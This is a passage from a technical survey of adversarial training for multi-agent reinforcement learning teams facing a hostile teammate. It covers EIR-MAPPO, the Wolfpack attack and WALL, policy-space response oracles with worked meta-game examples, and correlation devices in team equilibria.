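$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i,b_i)\,Q_i\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[-\theta_i\,\nabla\log\hat\pi_i(\hat a_i\mid h_i,\theta)\,Q_i\big],$$

where $b_i$ is the agent's belief and $Q_i$ the estimated return. The first gradient improves the team's policy and vanishes if the agent is hostile. The second improves the adversary's policy and vanishes if the agent is loyal.

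If both sides learn at the same speed, the team may train against attacks that are weak or out of date. Li and colleagues therefore let the adversary learn faster, so that it stays close to a best response while the team changes slowly. Giving the adversary a higher learning rate made training unstable in the matrix game, so they gave both sides the same rate and updated the adversary more often. The team learned in one of every ten rounds in the matrix game, and in one of every five in foraging and StarCraft.

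They also prove that, under six assumptions, the two sides converge to an equilibrium with probability 1.

- The learning rates add up to infinity but their squares don't, and the team's rate becomes negligible compared with the adversary's, after weighting each by how often that side acts.
- The action values change smoothly, without sudden jumps.
- Training visits every combination of state, action and type infinitely often.
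- The errors in the updates average out to zero.
- An equilibrium exists that attracts the learning process from every starting point.
- The policies' parameters stay bounded.

The proof also assumes that the critic learns faster than either side. Li and colleagues argue that extra updates for the adversary leave the proof intact, but their experiments don't meet the first condition because they use fixed learning rates, whose squares add up to infinity, and a fixed ratio of updates, which never becomes negligible. The assumption about the equilibrium is stronger still, because it rules out endless cycling. Li and colleagues describe convergence without restrictive assumptions as an open problem.

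### How well the belief-based team does

Li and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO in the matrix game, in Level-Based Foraging with four agents, and in the four-against-three StarCraft fight. They trained each method with five random seeds and then attacked each agent in each of the five resulting teams, for a total of 10 attacks in the matrix game and 20 in each of the other tasks.

Against these new adversaries, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest return thought possible under attack (50 in the matrix game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft). It also did about as well as a version that was told the true types. Without an attack, its return was similar to ordinary MAPPO's.

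Li and colleagues report average gains over the competing methods of 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft. Besides learned adversaries, these averages include teammates acting at random, small hostile changes to one agent's observations, and adversaries trained against one method and used against another. They therefore do not measure improvement in the worst-case return.

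In the StarCraft games, EIR-MAPPO's team had learned to pull wounded units back while a healthy one moved forward to shield them, and to concentrate its fire on one enemy at a time. An *ex ante* version without beliefs sometimes retreated well but split its fire between two enemies. In one game, the hostile unit advanced as if to help. Two wounded allies fell back to let it take over, and the enemy killed the remaining ally at once.

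This comparison may overstate the value of beliefs. According to the published settings, only the belief network is recurrent, so removing it also removes the agents' memory of what their teammates did. A better comparison would give the *ex ante* team a recurrent policy.

The tasks also favoured a successful defence. Three loyal units can still match three enemies after one ally turns hostile. In foraging, Li and colleagues switched off collisions so that the hostile agent couldn't cause a permanent deadlock by blocking the others. A team that shares real corridors would still face this kind of blocking.

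### Attacking the agents that come to help

A team can learn to cope with one faulty agent by having the others cover for it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that disrupts this support. The attacker disrupts one randomly chosen agent for a single step, then disrupts the agents most likely to help it over the next few steps. With three follow-up steps per attack and two attacks per game, the attacker interferes in eight steps.

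The attack uses a learned team value $Q^{tot}$, such as the one in QMIX. For each agent under attack, it picks the action with the lowest team value. It finds the likely helpers in the following steps.

1. It calculates how much the first disruption lowers the team value, $\Delta Q = Q^{tot}(s,\mathbf a)-Q^{tot}(s,\tilde{\mathbf a})$, where $\tilde{\mathbf a}$ includes the altered action.
2. It takes one imaginary learning step on the other agents' action values to make up for this loss.
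3. It converts each agent's old and new values into action probabilities and measures how far these have moved apart.
4. It selects the $m$ agents whose probabilities changed the most.

The method measures change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a p(a)\log\big(p(a)/p'(a)\big)$, where $p$ and $p'$ are the old and new probabilities. If one agent's probabilities go from $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ to $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$, the divergence is about 0.21. If another's go from $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ to $(0.55, 0.35, 0.1)$, it is about 0.006. With $m = 1$, the attack would next target the agent with the larger divergence. The method thus predicts which agents would have to adapt before any of them does. Choosing the agents nearest to the first victim instead made the attack weaker.

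A separate network predicts how the game will continue and estimates how much an attack at each of the next 20 steps would lower the team value. The attacker favours the most damaging moments but chooses partly at random.

Lee and colleagues trained teams against this attack, a method they called WALL, and compared it with several alternatives in six StarCraft battles. One alternative disrupts random agents at random times. RARL trains one adversary tailored to the current team, RAP draws from several such adversaries, and ROMANCE trains against an evolving set of attackers that each disrupt one agent at a time. The table gives the average percentage of games won across the six battles.

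| Training method | No attack | Random attack | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random disruptions | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL also won more games than the other methods against the attacks they had trained on, and its performance without an attack did not drop. The effect of the Wolfpack attack varied widely between battles. In a fight between two squads of eight marines, it cut ordinary QMIX's win rate to 11.4%, while WALL still won 83.6% of its games. In a battle of three Stalkers against three Zealots, ordinary QMIX still won 84.4% under the attack.

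These results are indirect evidence about a taken-over teammate. Wolfpack disrupts several agents for a few steps, whereas a takeover gives the adversary control of one agent for the whole game. Wolfpack also chooses the worst action at each moment instead of learning a long plan. None of the four conditions in the table tests WALL against an adversary that spends a whole game misleading its allies.

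### Getting stuck with a cautious policy

Adversarial training can leave a team with a poor policy even when a better one would do well with both loyal and hostile partners. Suppose two foragers can each collect small items or go to a heavy item that takes both of them to lift. The team earns 10 if both go to the heavy item, 2 if both collect small items, and 1 if one does each.

Let $y$ be the probability that the partner goes to the heavy item. The team earns $9y + 1$ on average if the forager goes to the heavy item, compared with $2 - y$ if it collects small items. The difference is $10y - 1$, so learning moves the forager towards the heavy item only if $y$ is above 0.1.

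Now let the partner be hostile in half of the training games and do no useful work in them. In those games, the forager earns 1 with small items and nothing at the heavy one. The average difference becomes

$$\tfrac12(10y-1)+\tfrac12(-1)=5y-1,$$

and $y$ has to be above 0.2. If both foragers start below that level, they drift towards small items and average 1.5. Going to the heavy item would average 5 even with a hostile partner in half of the games, but neither forager can get there by changing its own policy a little. Small items are a local optimum, and the adversary has made it easier to fall into.

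Too strong an attack early in training makes this worse, because the team may rarely receive the reward for working together. Phan and colleagues attribute M3DDPG's poor results to this. In both of their studies, teams trained with only one loyal agent improved quickly at first and then declined. In the 2021 study's factory, the antagonists had learned to stall the one agent still working. Lee and colleagues similarly found that learning deteriorated when Wolfpack's follow-up attack targeted four of eight marines instead of three.

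One remedy is to start from a team that already cooperates ($y$ close to 1 in the example). Lee and colleagues started every method in their comparison from a QMIX team that had trained for a million steps. Games without a takeover also help, since they keep rewarding the team for working together.

### Overfitting to the training adversary

The adversary can also get stuck on a weaker attack. If it only learns to desert, the team learns to manage without the deserter but may still be unable to cope with a teammate that lures the others into a trap. The team's return against the training adversary rises, but its worst-case return may hardly change.

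The StarCraft results show this clearly. ROMANCE won 87.5% of its games against its own kind of attacker but only 59.1% against Wolfpack. A team trained with random disruptions, a much weaker attack, did slightly better against Wolfpack, winning 63.5%. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner had the same problem against a new adversary.

Varying the attack seems to reduce overfitting. Lee and colleagues found that choosing Wolfpack's first victim at random produced more robust teams than always choosing the agent whose disruption lowered the team value most. Attacking only at the most damaging moments also made the trained teams less robust. WALL may still have overfitted to the Wolfpack pattern, since the Wolfpack attackers in its test had the same design as those in training, with different random seeds.

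A belief network adds another way to overfit, because it learns to recognise hostile agents from the training adversary's behaviour. An adversary that behaves differently may pass as loyal for longer, and a loyal agent that makes unusual moves may look hostile.

### Cycling and why to keep old adversaries

In some games, the team and the adversary can keep learning forever without the team becoming more robust. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. Suppose the team earns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The team starts with rock, and each side always switches to a best response to the other's latest choice.

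| Round | Adversary switches to | Team switches to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | Scissors |
| 2 | Rock | Paper |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock |

After three rounds, the team is back where it started. It beat the current adversary after every switch, so a plot of its training results would show regular success. But its worst-case return was −1 throughout, even though it could have guaranteed an average of 0 by choosing each option a third of the time. The corridor game cycles in the same way.

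Smaller learning steps don't necessarily prevent this, because the two policies can circle the equilibrium instead of jumping between extremes. A trainer can look for cycling by saving the adversary at regular intervals and testing the latest team against every saved version. If the team now loses to an adversary it used to beat, it has forgotten an earlier defence.

The team can also train against the saved adversaries. In the example, it would face paper, rock and scissors equally often after the third round. Every fixed choice then earns 0 on average, so the team no longer gains anything by returning to rock. But it gains nothing by randomising either, and if it settles on any one choice, a new adversary can beat it every time.

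The team therefore has to keep its own old policies too. If it picks among its old rock, scissors and paper policies with equal probability, no adversary that chooses without seeing the pick can push the team's average score below 0. Policy-space response oracles keep policies for both sides and calculate how often to use each one.

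## Growing populations of teams and adversaries with policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, grew out of an older method for games with too many options to list, the double oracle algorithm.

### The double oracle algorithm

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) considers a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent watches through hidden sensors. The robot picks a path and the opponent picks where to put the sensors, each without knowing the other's choice. The robot is penalized for the time it spends in view. This is a zero-sum game whose payoff table has a row for every path and a column for every sensor placement, and the number of paths is very large. But if the opponent draws its placement from known probabilities, an ordinary planning algorithm quickly finds the best path, and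 a procedure that does this is called a best-response oracle.

Their first algorithm lists every placement but only a few paths. In each round, it works out the opponent's best mixture of placements against the listed paths, then uses the oracle to find the best path against that mixture. It adds that path to the list if it is new and stops otherwise. This works only if all the placements fit in memory. Two sensors and 100 possible locations give 4,950 placements, each with its own cost map, and McMahan and colleagues considered that too many to store. Their double oracle algorithm therefore starts with short lists of both paths and placements, and uses a second oracle to add placements.

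Short lists can be enough because an equilibrium may use only a few of the available options. In one of McMahan and colleagues' maps, the opponent could put a sensor in any of four places, facing any of eight directions, and four of these 32 placements carried 99% of the probability in the opponent's best mixture. They found that algorithms with oracles solved their path-planning problem at least ten times as fast as a direct calculation over the full game.

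### The loop for a taken-over teammate

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the planning algorithm with deep reinforcement learning. Rows and columns became trained policies, and each entry an average over simulated games. They also allowed any rule for weighting the listed policies, whereas the double oracle algorithm always uses an equilibrium. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of methods that study games through simulation, treats this freedom as PSRO's main innovation.

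In a takeover test, the loyal agents count as one player because they share a return, and the adversary is the other player. The loop has five steps.

1. Start with at least one policy for each side. A team policy covers all the agents, and an adversary policy covers the taken-over one. Lanctot and colleagues start each side with a policy that acts at random, but a tester could start with the existing team.
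2. Fill the meta-game. Every team policy plays several hundred games against every adversary policy, and the average team return goes into the table.
3. Solve the meta-game. The result is a meta-strategy for each side, which gives the probability of using each policy in its population.
4. Train a new policy for each side. The team trains against adversaries drawn from the adversary's meta-strategy, and the new adversary trains against teams drawn from the team's. Each draw lasts for a whole game.
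5. Add both policies to their populations and return to step 2, playing only the new pairings. Stop when neither side's training produces a worthwhile improvement.

If $M(D,A)$ is the team's average return with policy $D$ against adversary $A$, and $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_A$ are the two meta-strategies, an equilibrium solver finds

$$\max_{\sigma_T}\ \min_{\sigma_A}\ \sum_{D,A}\sigma_T(D)\,\sigma_A(A)\,M(D,A).$$

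McMahan and colleagues assumed that the robot can't tell when a sensor sees it, so it has nothing to react to. A team, however, sees what a hostile member does and can react. PSRO can handle such reactions because every entry in the population is a complete policy, whose actions may depend on anything in an agent's history.

The loyal agents also all have to use the same team policy in any one game, so they need a shared random signal. The next section covers the case in which the hostile agent sees that signal too.

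Few published studies apply this loop to a taken-over teammate. ℜ-MACRL, described in detail later, uses it against an attacker that corrupts messages. The procedure above for a fully controlled teammate therefore mostly extends work on other games.

### Who is hostile in the meta-game

If chance picks the hostile agent, an adversary policy needs instructions for every position. Let $A_v$ be the part that controls agent $v$. With $N$ equally likely positions, each entry is an average:

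$$M(D,A)=\frac1N\sum_{v=1}^{N}J(D_{-v},A_v).$$

If the adversary picks which agent to take over, that choice is part of its strategy. Each column then stands for a pair $(v,\hat\pi_v)$, the agent taken over and the adversary's policy for it, and the entry is the return $J(D_{-v},\hat\pi_v)$. For a team of four, the oracle trains one adversary for each position and adds to the population the one that lowers the return the most.

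The two versions can lead to different teams. Suppose one team plan relies on agent 2 and earns 12 if agent 1 is hostile but only 4 if agent 2 is. A second plan relies on agent 1 and earns 4 if agent 1 is hostile and 12 if agent 2 is. If the hostile agent is chosen by chance, with equal probability, each plan averages 8 and mixing them makes no difference. If the adversary chooses, a team that always uses the same plan earns only 4, but a team that picks a plan at random for each game still averages 8, provided the adversary can't see which one it picked.

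A tester who also cares about clean returns can weight each entry as in adversarial training, which gives $(1-q)J(D)+q\,M(D,A)$. The adversary can't affect the first term, so its best response stays the same and the game is still zero-sum.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. The meta-game starts with two team policies and two adversaries.

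| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 18 | 6 |
| D2 | 8 | 14 |

If the team plays D1 with probability $p$, it earns $8+10p$ against A1 and $14-8p$ against A2. These are equal at $p=1/3$, where the team earns 11.33. In equilibrium, the adversary plays A1 with probability 4/9 and A2 with probability 5/9.

The team's oracle now trains against that mixture and finds D3, which earns 15 against A1 and 11 against A2. Its average is

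$$15\times\tfrac49+11\times\tfrac59\approx12.78,$$

a gain of 1.44 for the team. The adversary's oracle trains against the team's mixture and finds A3, which holds D1 to 12 and D2 to 6. The team's average falls to

$$12\times\tfrac13+6\times\tfrac23=8,$$

a gain of 3.33 for the adversary.

The two gains add up to an exploitability of 4.78, though some researchers divide this sum by the number of players. If both oracles found true best responses, the gains also bound the value of the full game. The team's current mixture guarantees it 8, and no team policy can earn more than 12.78 against the adversary's current mixture. The true value lies between these bounds, and the difference between them is the exploitability.

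The tester next plays the new pairings, including D3 against A3, which earns 10.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| D2 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| D3 | 15 | 11 | 10 |

In the new equilibrium, the team plays D1 with probability 1/7 and D3 with probability 6/7. It earns 72/7, or about 10.29, against either A2 or A3, and more against A1. The adversary plays A2 with probability 2/7 and A3 with probability 5/7. D2 would earn only 8.29 against this mixture, so the team stops using D2.

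The first table overstated the team's robustness. It listed a guaranteed return of 11.33, but the same mixture of D1 and D2 earned only 8 once A3 was added. The new value of 10.29 may also be too high, since it accounts for only three adversaries.

The meta-game's value fell although the team improved. Adding only D3 would have raised it to 12.2, while adding only A3 would have lowered it to 9.43. A tester therefore can't judge progress from this value alone. Comparing the old and new mixtures against the same adversaries is more informative. Against all three, the old mixture's lowest return is 8 and the new one's is 10.29.

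### When the loop reaches an equilibrium

With an equilibrium solver, the loop always reaches a Nash equilibrium of the full game if each side has finitely many policies, the meta-game's entries are exact and both oracles return exact best responses. Each round either adds at least one new policy or ends the search, and the number of policies is finite, so the search must end. When it does, neither side can improve its result by switching to any other policy, inside or outside the populations. In rock-paper-scissors, alternating best responses cycle forever, but the loop has all three options after two rounds and then stops.

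PSRO can still need an impractical number of rounds, because even a toy task can have an astronomical number of policies. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a worst-case result for solvers that use only the returns in the current meta-game. For any such solver and any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ options per player in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every option first, which takes at least $N-1$ rounds.

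In some of these games, one option beats all the others, and the loop adds it last. A solver designed with knowledge of the full table could reach it in three rounds. Zhang and colleagues constructed the games to be as hard as possible for a given solver, so the theorem doesn't predict how long PSRO would take on a foraging team, but it does rule out a general guarantee that a short run will be enough.

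Exact oracles are also a strong assumption, especially for the team. The team's best response, unlike the adversary's, is a policy for several agents with separate observations, so finding it means solving a Dec-POMDP. In practice, the team's oracle would be a cooperative training method such as MAPPO or QMIX, which can get stuck on a cautious policy.

### What a weak oracle does to the measurement

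A weak oracle makes exploitability look lower than it is. Suppose the adversary's training in the worked example had missed A3 and instead found a policy that holds D1 to 13 and D2 to 9. The team would earn 10.33 against it, so the adversary's measured gain would be 1.00 instead of 3.33. Adding the team's gain of 1.44 would give a measured exploitability of 2.44, about half the true figure.

If neither oracle found an improvement, the measured exploitability would be zero and the loop would stop at a value of 11.33, even though some adversary can hold the team to 8.

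The team's oracle can fail too. If it had missed D3, the upper bound of 12.78 would have come out too low, and the tester would have underestimated how much better the team could do. The tester would have missed a chance to improve the team, but the existing team would not have looked safer than it is.

### Which mixture to train against

The solver affects training as well as the final result, because its mixture determines what the next policies train against. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the strategy exploration problem as finding a set of policies that represents the full game well with the least computation.

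A Nash solver often gives some policies zero probability. In the second table above, the adversary's equilibrium leaves out A1, so the next team policy would not train against A1 and might do badly against it. A later round can bring A1 back, but the team then uses that round to relearn an old defence. Lanctot and colleagues argued that policies trained only against equilibrium mixtures overfit to them. They proposed projected replicator dynamics (PRD), which moves probability towards policies that do better than average but keeps a minimum probability for every policy.

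*Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) lists several alternatives. A uniform solver gives every policy the same probability. AlphaRank weights policies by how often an evolutionary process would use them in the long run. A correlated equilibrium uses a common signal to coordinate the players' choices, which makes more sense in games that aren't zero-sum.

Keeping some weight on every adversary also helps in a takeover test, because a team at equilibrium may still handle other adversaries badly. In the narrow kitchen from the section on self-sabotage, a partner that blocks the plates holds every cook to 0 soups. At equilibrium, the adversary always blocks them. No cook can gain against it, so the measured exploitability is zero and the loop stops, even though the cook may still collide with every partner that walks the other way.

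With a uniform solver, the same cook would also train against the two walking partners. A policy that watches its partner and matches its direction could serve 10, 10 and 0 soups against the three adversaries, an average of 6.67. A cook that always walks clockwise averages 4.

### Choosing policies by what they add

Zhang and colleagues propose to choose each new policy by how much it would improve the whole population. They use population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the available policies can achieve:

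$$\mathcal{PE}(\Pi^r)=\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(\Pi^r)}\epsilon(\sigma).$$

Here $\Pi^r$ is the set of policies found so far, $\Delta(\Pi^r)$ is the set of mixtures of those policies, and $\epsilon(\sigma)$ is the exploitability of the mixture $\sigma$ in the full game.

In the worked example, the first equilibrium mixture of D1 and D2 earns the team only 8 against A3. If the team played D1 with probability 4/7 instead, it would earn at least 9.43 against each of the three adversaries. D1 and D2 can therefore guarantee more than the first mixture does, and a new team policy is useful if it raises that guarantee further.

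A good response to the current mixture doesn't always raise the team's best guarantee. Suppose the team's training had found D4 instead of D3, and D4 earns 17, 10 and 6 against A1, A2 and A3. D4 averages 13.11 against the first adversary mixture, compared with 12.78 for D3. But adding D4 leaves the guarantee at 9.43, while adding D3 raises it to 10.29.

Global PSRO turns this into a two-phase procedure.

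1. Form several mixtures of the current population. One comes from an ordinary solver and the others are random.
2. Train a response to each mixture. A single network does this for all of them by taking the mixture's probabilities as an extra input.
3. Estimate the population exploitability that would result from adding each response. The method repeatedly adjusts a mixture and trains an opponent against it.
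4. Add the response with the lowest estimate, together with the opponent trained during that estimate.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. Each game is a contest between two individual players, so none of them tests a takeover. The table shows estimated population exploitability in Goofspiel with 13 cards, averaged over four runs. Lower values are better, and all methods trained for the same number of game steps.

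| Method | After 38.4 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO with PRD | 0.569 | 0.366 |
| PSRO with uniform weights | 0.369 | 0.230 |
| PSRO with Nash | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with AlphaRank | 0.292 | 0.178 |
| Global PSRO | 0.160 | 0.046 |

Global PSRO did better after a quarter of the budget than the standard solvers did with all of it. PRD came last, although Lanctot and colleagues had introduced it to reduce overfitting. AlphaRank's final advantage over Nash is smaller than the variation between runs, so the table doesn't show a clear winner among the standard solvers.

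The advantage also depends on the size of the game. In Kuhn poker, the smallest of the games, PSRO with a Nash solver performed about as well as Global PSRO and sometimes slightly better. The small meta-game soon resembles the full game there, so considering strategies outside it adds little.

The exploitability figures for the larger Goofspiel game are estimates from trained opponents. Global PSRO's estimate rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between two measurements, probably because of measurement error, since adding policies can't make the true value worse. The final difference of about 0.13 from the best standard solver is much larger than this rise.

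### The cost of the loop

The computation grows quickly, as in this example with a foraging team of four. If the adversary picks its victim, each round takes one training run for the team and four for the adversary, so 20 rounds take 100 runs. If each side starts with one policy and adds one per round, the final meta-game has 21 policies on each side and 441 pairings. At 500 games per pairing, filling it takes 220,500 games on top of the training.

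Treating the loyal agents as one player keeps the table manageable. If each of the four agents had its own population of 21 policies, the table would need $21^4$, or 194,481, entries. However, training the team's oracle then requires coordinating several agents at once.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the number of training games by using the same games to train both sides. Standard PSRO plays separate games to train each player's new policy. This method records one batch of games in which all players follow the current meta-strategies, then trains all the new policies on that batch.

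A new policy trained this way learns only from the actions in the recording, which may not include the ones a best response requires. In Kuhn poker, which is small enough for the recording to cover almost everything, the plain method stayed close to PSRO. In Leduc poker, it stopped improving while PSRO's exploitability continued to fall.

The most successful fix was to have each player, at each step, use the policy it is currently training with probability $\delta$ and its meta-strategy otherwise. With $\delta=0.5$, this shared method came close to PSRO's accuracy in Leduc poker using one million training games instead of two million, over 100 rounds with 10,000 games per best response. Going back to separate training every tenth round matched PSRO's accuracy with about 1.1 million games.

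Two other fixes worked less well. One let a new policy depart from the old meta-strategy only where there was enough recorded data, which left the policy too cautious. The other added random actions, which helped most at $\delta=0.1$ but was worse than adding none when $\delta$ was above 0.4.

Bighashdel and colleagues also prove a bound for two-player zero-sum games. If each oracle comes within $\varepsilon$ of a best response to the altered behaviour, no player can gain more than

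$$\varepsilon+2R\delta$$

by changing its strategy, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At $\delta=0.5$, the second term equals $R$, so the bound says nothing useful about the setting that worked best. The proof also treats $\delta$ as if it limited the departure over a whole game, although a player can depart from its meta-strategy at every step. With $\delta=0.1$ and ten steps, the chance of at least one departure is already about 65%. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem.

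Besides poker, they used three simulated tasks with moving agents. In Simple Tag, two agents chase a runner. In Simple Adversary, two cooperating agents face one opponent, and Simple Push has one agent on each side. They treated each side as one player, following Team-PSRO (covered in the next section). They ran 50 rounds with 50,000 games per best response.

Computing an exact best response is infeasible in these tasks, so exploitability was estimated by training three new candidates for each player, with 100,000 games each, and keeping the best one. By this measure, the shared method with $\delta=0.5$ did about as well as PSRO, and both did better than independent or centralised training without PSRO. The tests cover conflict between teams, but none includes a team member that works against its own team.

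Shared games might be less useful in a takeover test. If the adversary's current mixture always takes over agent 4, the recorded games contain no examples of agent 1 acting as an adversary. The tester would need extra games for the other positions, which would reduce the savings.

### Oracles that write code

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that writes each policy as a program. The model receives the rules of the game, a description of the programming interface, and either the current opponents' source code or a summary of their behaviour. It then writes a program meant to beat them, which is added to the population. The rest of the loop works as before.

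They compared three ways of using Gemini 2.5 Pro over 20 rounds. The simplest accepted the model's first program. The second let the model revise a losing program up to ten times, using the program's score as feedback. The third used AlphaEvolve, a system that keeps many programs, has a language model modify them and favours those with high scores.

In one test, Hennes and colleagues measured the final mixtures in 100-hand matches of Leduc poker against three fixed opponents. One always calls, one folds whenever it can, and one plays a strategy that is close to equilibrium for a single hand.

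| Oracle | Average return | Loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Language model, first program | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Language model with revisions | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 |

Among the three code-writing versions, more searching reduced the worst loss in this test. The numbers don't measure true exploitability, though, because nobody trained an opponent against the final mixtures. The programs always did worst against the near-equilibrium player, which doesn't look for their particular weaknesses, so an opponent trained to exploit them might win much more.

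The second test was rock-paper-scissors in matches of 1,000 throws against 43 programs, mostly entries to old competitions. The mixture from AlphaEvolve lost 25.2 points on average to its toughest opponent, while the one from PSRO with reinforcement learning lost 423.2. The reinforcement learning mixture is a poor baseline for judging AlphaEvolve's because it did far worse than random play, which loses nothing on average.

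When the language model wrote programs in a single attempt, the final mixture's worst loss was 66.7 if the model was given descriptions of the current opponents and 614.2 if it was not. A code-writing oracle for a takeover test would therefore probably need information about how the team behaves, which is harder to supply if the team consists of neural networks.

Neither game has a cooperative team, so the results don't show how well the method would find a hostile teammate's best strategy. The method's main attraction for a tester is that people can read its policies. Hennes and colleagues could see that their best Leduc program estimated how often an opponent folds, and that it stopped bluffing against one that never did. Similarly, a hostile forager's code might show that the forager waits until the others surround a heavy item before walking away. But Hennes and colleagues leave games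 with large, complicated observations, such as StarCraft, as an open problem.

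## Whether the taken-over agent knows the team's random choice

PSRO produces a mixture of joint policies. In the first meta-game of the worked example, the team plays D1 in a third of its games and D2 in the rest. To do this, the loyal agents have to draw one policy before each game and all follow it. If three loyal agents drew separately with these probabilities, they would agree in only $(1/3)^3+(2/3)^3=1/3$ of their games. In the other two thirds, they would play a combination of D1 and D2 that isn't in the table and nobody trained.

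Bighashdel and colleagues point out that a single player who remembers everything it has seen and done can replace a mixture of whole policies with one policy that randomises at each step (Kuhn's theorem). In a team, however, each agent remembers only its own history, so if the agents randomise separately, their choices are no longer correlated. To keep them correlated, the agents need shared randomness, such as a random number that all of them receive before the game.

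### What a common coin is worth

Suppose two loyal agents and a hostile one each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The team scores 1 if the loyal agents choose the same bit and the hostile agent chooses the other, and 0 otherwise.

The value is exactly 1/2 when the loyal agents share a coin that the hostile agent can't see. If they both copy the coin, the team scores half of the time, whatever the hostile agent does. No other method guarantees more, because the hostile agent can flip a fair coin of its own. It then picks the other bit only half of the time, even if the loyal agents always match each other.

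Now suppose the loyal agents randomise independently and choose 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The team scores with probability $pq$ if the hostile agent picks 0, and with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$ if it picks 1. The product of these two numbers is

$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q)\le\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16},$$

so the smaller one can't be above 1/4. With two fair coins, both equal 1/4, which is therefore the most that the team can guarantee.

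In *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, Celli and Gatti (2017) give a general version, in which a team scores only if all its members choose the same action as the adversary. With $k$ members and $m$ actions, the team guarantees $1/m$ with a common signal and $1/m^k$ without one. For four members and two actions, these values are 1/2 and 1/16.

### When the hostile agent sees the draw

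A common signal normally goes to every member of the team, including one that an adversary later controls. If the adversary can read that agent's memory, it knows which policy the others are using. In the coin game, it copies the coin and the team never scores, so a leaked common coin is worse than separate coins, which still guarantee 1/4.

The same calculation for the meta-game is a derivation from the invented numbers, not a published result. D1 earns 18 against A1 and 6 against A2, while D2 earns 8 and 14. If the adversary doesn't know the draw, the team's mixture guarantees 11.33. An adversary that knows it answers D1 with A2 and D2 with A1, so the same mixture earns

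$$\tfrac13\times6+\tfrac23\times8\approx7.33.$$

The team would do better to play D2 every time, which guarantees 8. More generally,

$$\max_{\sigma}\sum_D\sigma(D)\min_A M(D,A)=\max_D\min_A M(D,A),$$

because an average of worst cases can't exceed the best of them. Randomising between policies never helps against an adversary that always sees the draw.

If the taken-over agent sees the draw only with probability $\lambda$, the mixture earns $11.33-4\lambda$, which exceeds 8 if $\lambda$ is below 5/6. Mixing helps less once the population contains a policy that does reasonably well against every adversary. In the later meta-game with D3 and A3, the team's mixture guarantees 10.29 if the draw stays secret and 9.43 if it leaks, while D3 alone guarantees 10. Mixing with a secret draw therefore gains only 0.29 over D3, compared with a gain of 3.33 in the earlier meta-game, and the mixture beats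 D3 only if $\lambda$ is below one third.

The closest published treatment of the leak is Sun and Wang's insider, described earlier, but that insider sees every planned action, which is more than knowing the policy. If D1 itself randomises at each step, a hostile agent that knows the team drew D1 still can't be sure of its teammates' next moves. Sun and Wang's proof that a deterministic team policy is enough also assumes that the insider can replace its action at every step, with no limit on the total number of replacements.

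Outside reinforcement learning, *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) considers a defender who assigns guards at random and an attacker who partly observes the actual assignment. In most earlier models, the attacker knows only the probabilities. Xu and colleagues show that a key step in computing the defender's best strategy is NP-hard even in the simplest of these games, and their experiments confirm that defenders need to account for the leak.

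A tester can model the leak in PSRO by giving the adversary's oracle the drawn policy as an extra input. In the example, the oracle would find an adversary that limits D1 to 6 and D2 to 8. With this adversary added to the table as a column, an ordinary equilibrium solver picks D2 and returns a value of 8. Even without a leak, a hostile agent may work out the draw from its teammates' first moves. The standard loop trains the adversary against the mixture, so it can account for this if the adversary's policy has memory.

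### Team equilibria with and without a common signal

Game theorists have studied both ways of randomising. The team-maxmin equilibrium, which von Stengel and Koller (1997) introduced in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, describes a team whose members share a payoff but randomise independently. If $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the members' mixed strategies, $y$ is the adversary's and $U$ is the team's expected payoff, the team solves

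$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_k}\ \min_y\ U(x_1,\dots,x_k,y).$$

In the coin game, this gives 1/4. Celli and Gatti note that a team-maxmin equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium that is best for the team. Other Nash equilibria can be much worse. For example, if all three agents in the coin game always choose 0, the team scores nothing, but neither loyal agent can improve the result by switching alone.

Celli and Gatti add two versions with more coordination. In a team-maxmin equilibrium with a correlation device, or TMECor, a device draws a joint plan before the game and sends each member its part. In the version with a communication device, members also report what they see during the game and receive recommendations. More coordination can't lower the team's value, since the members can ignore the device.

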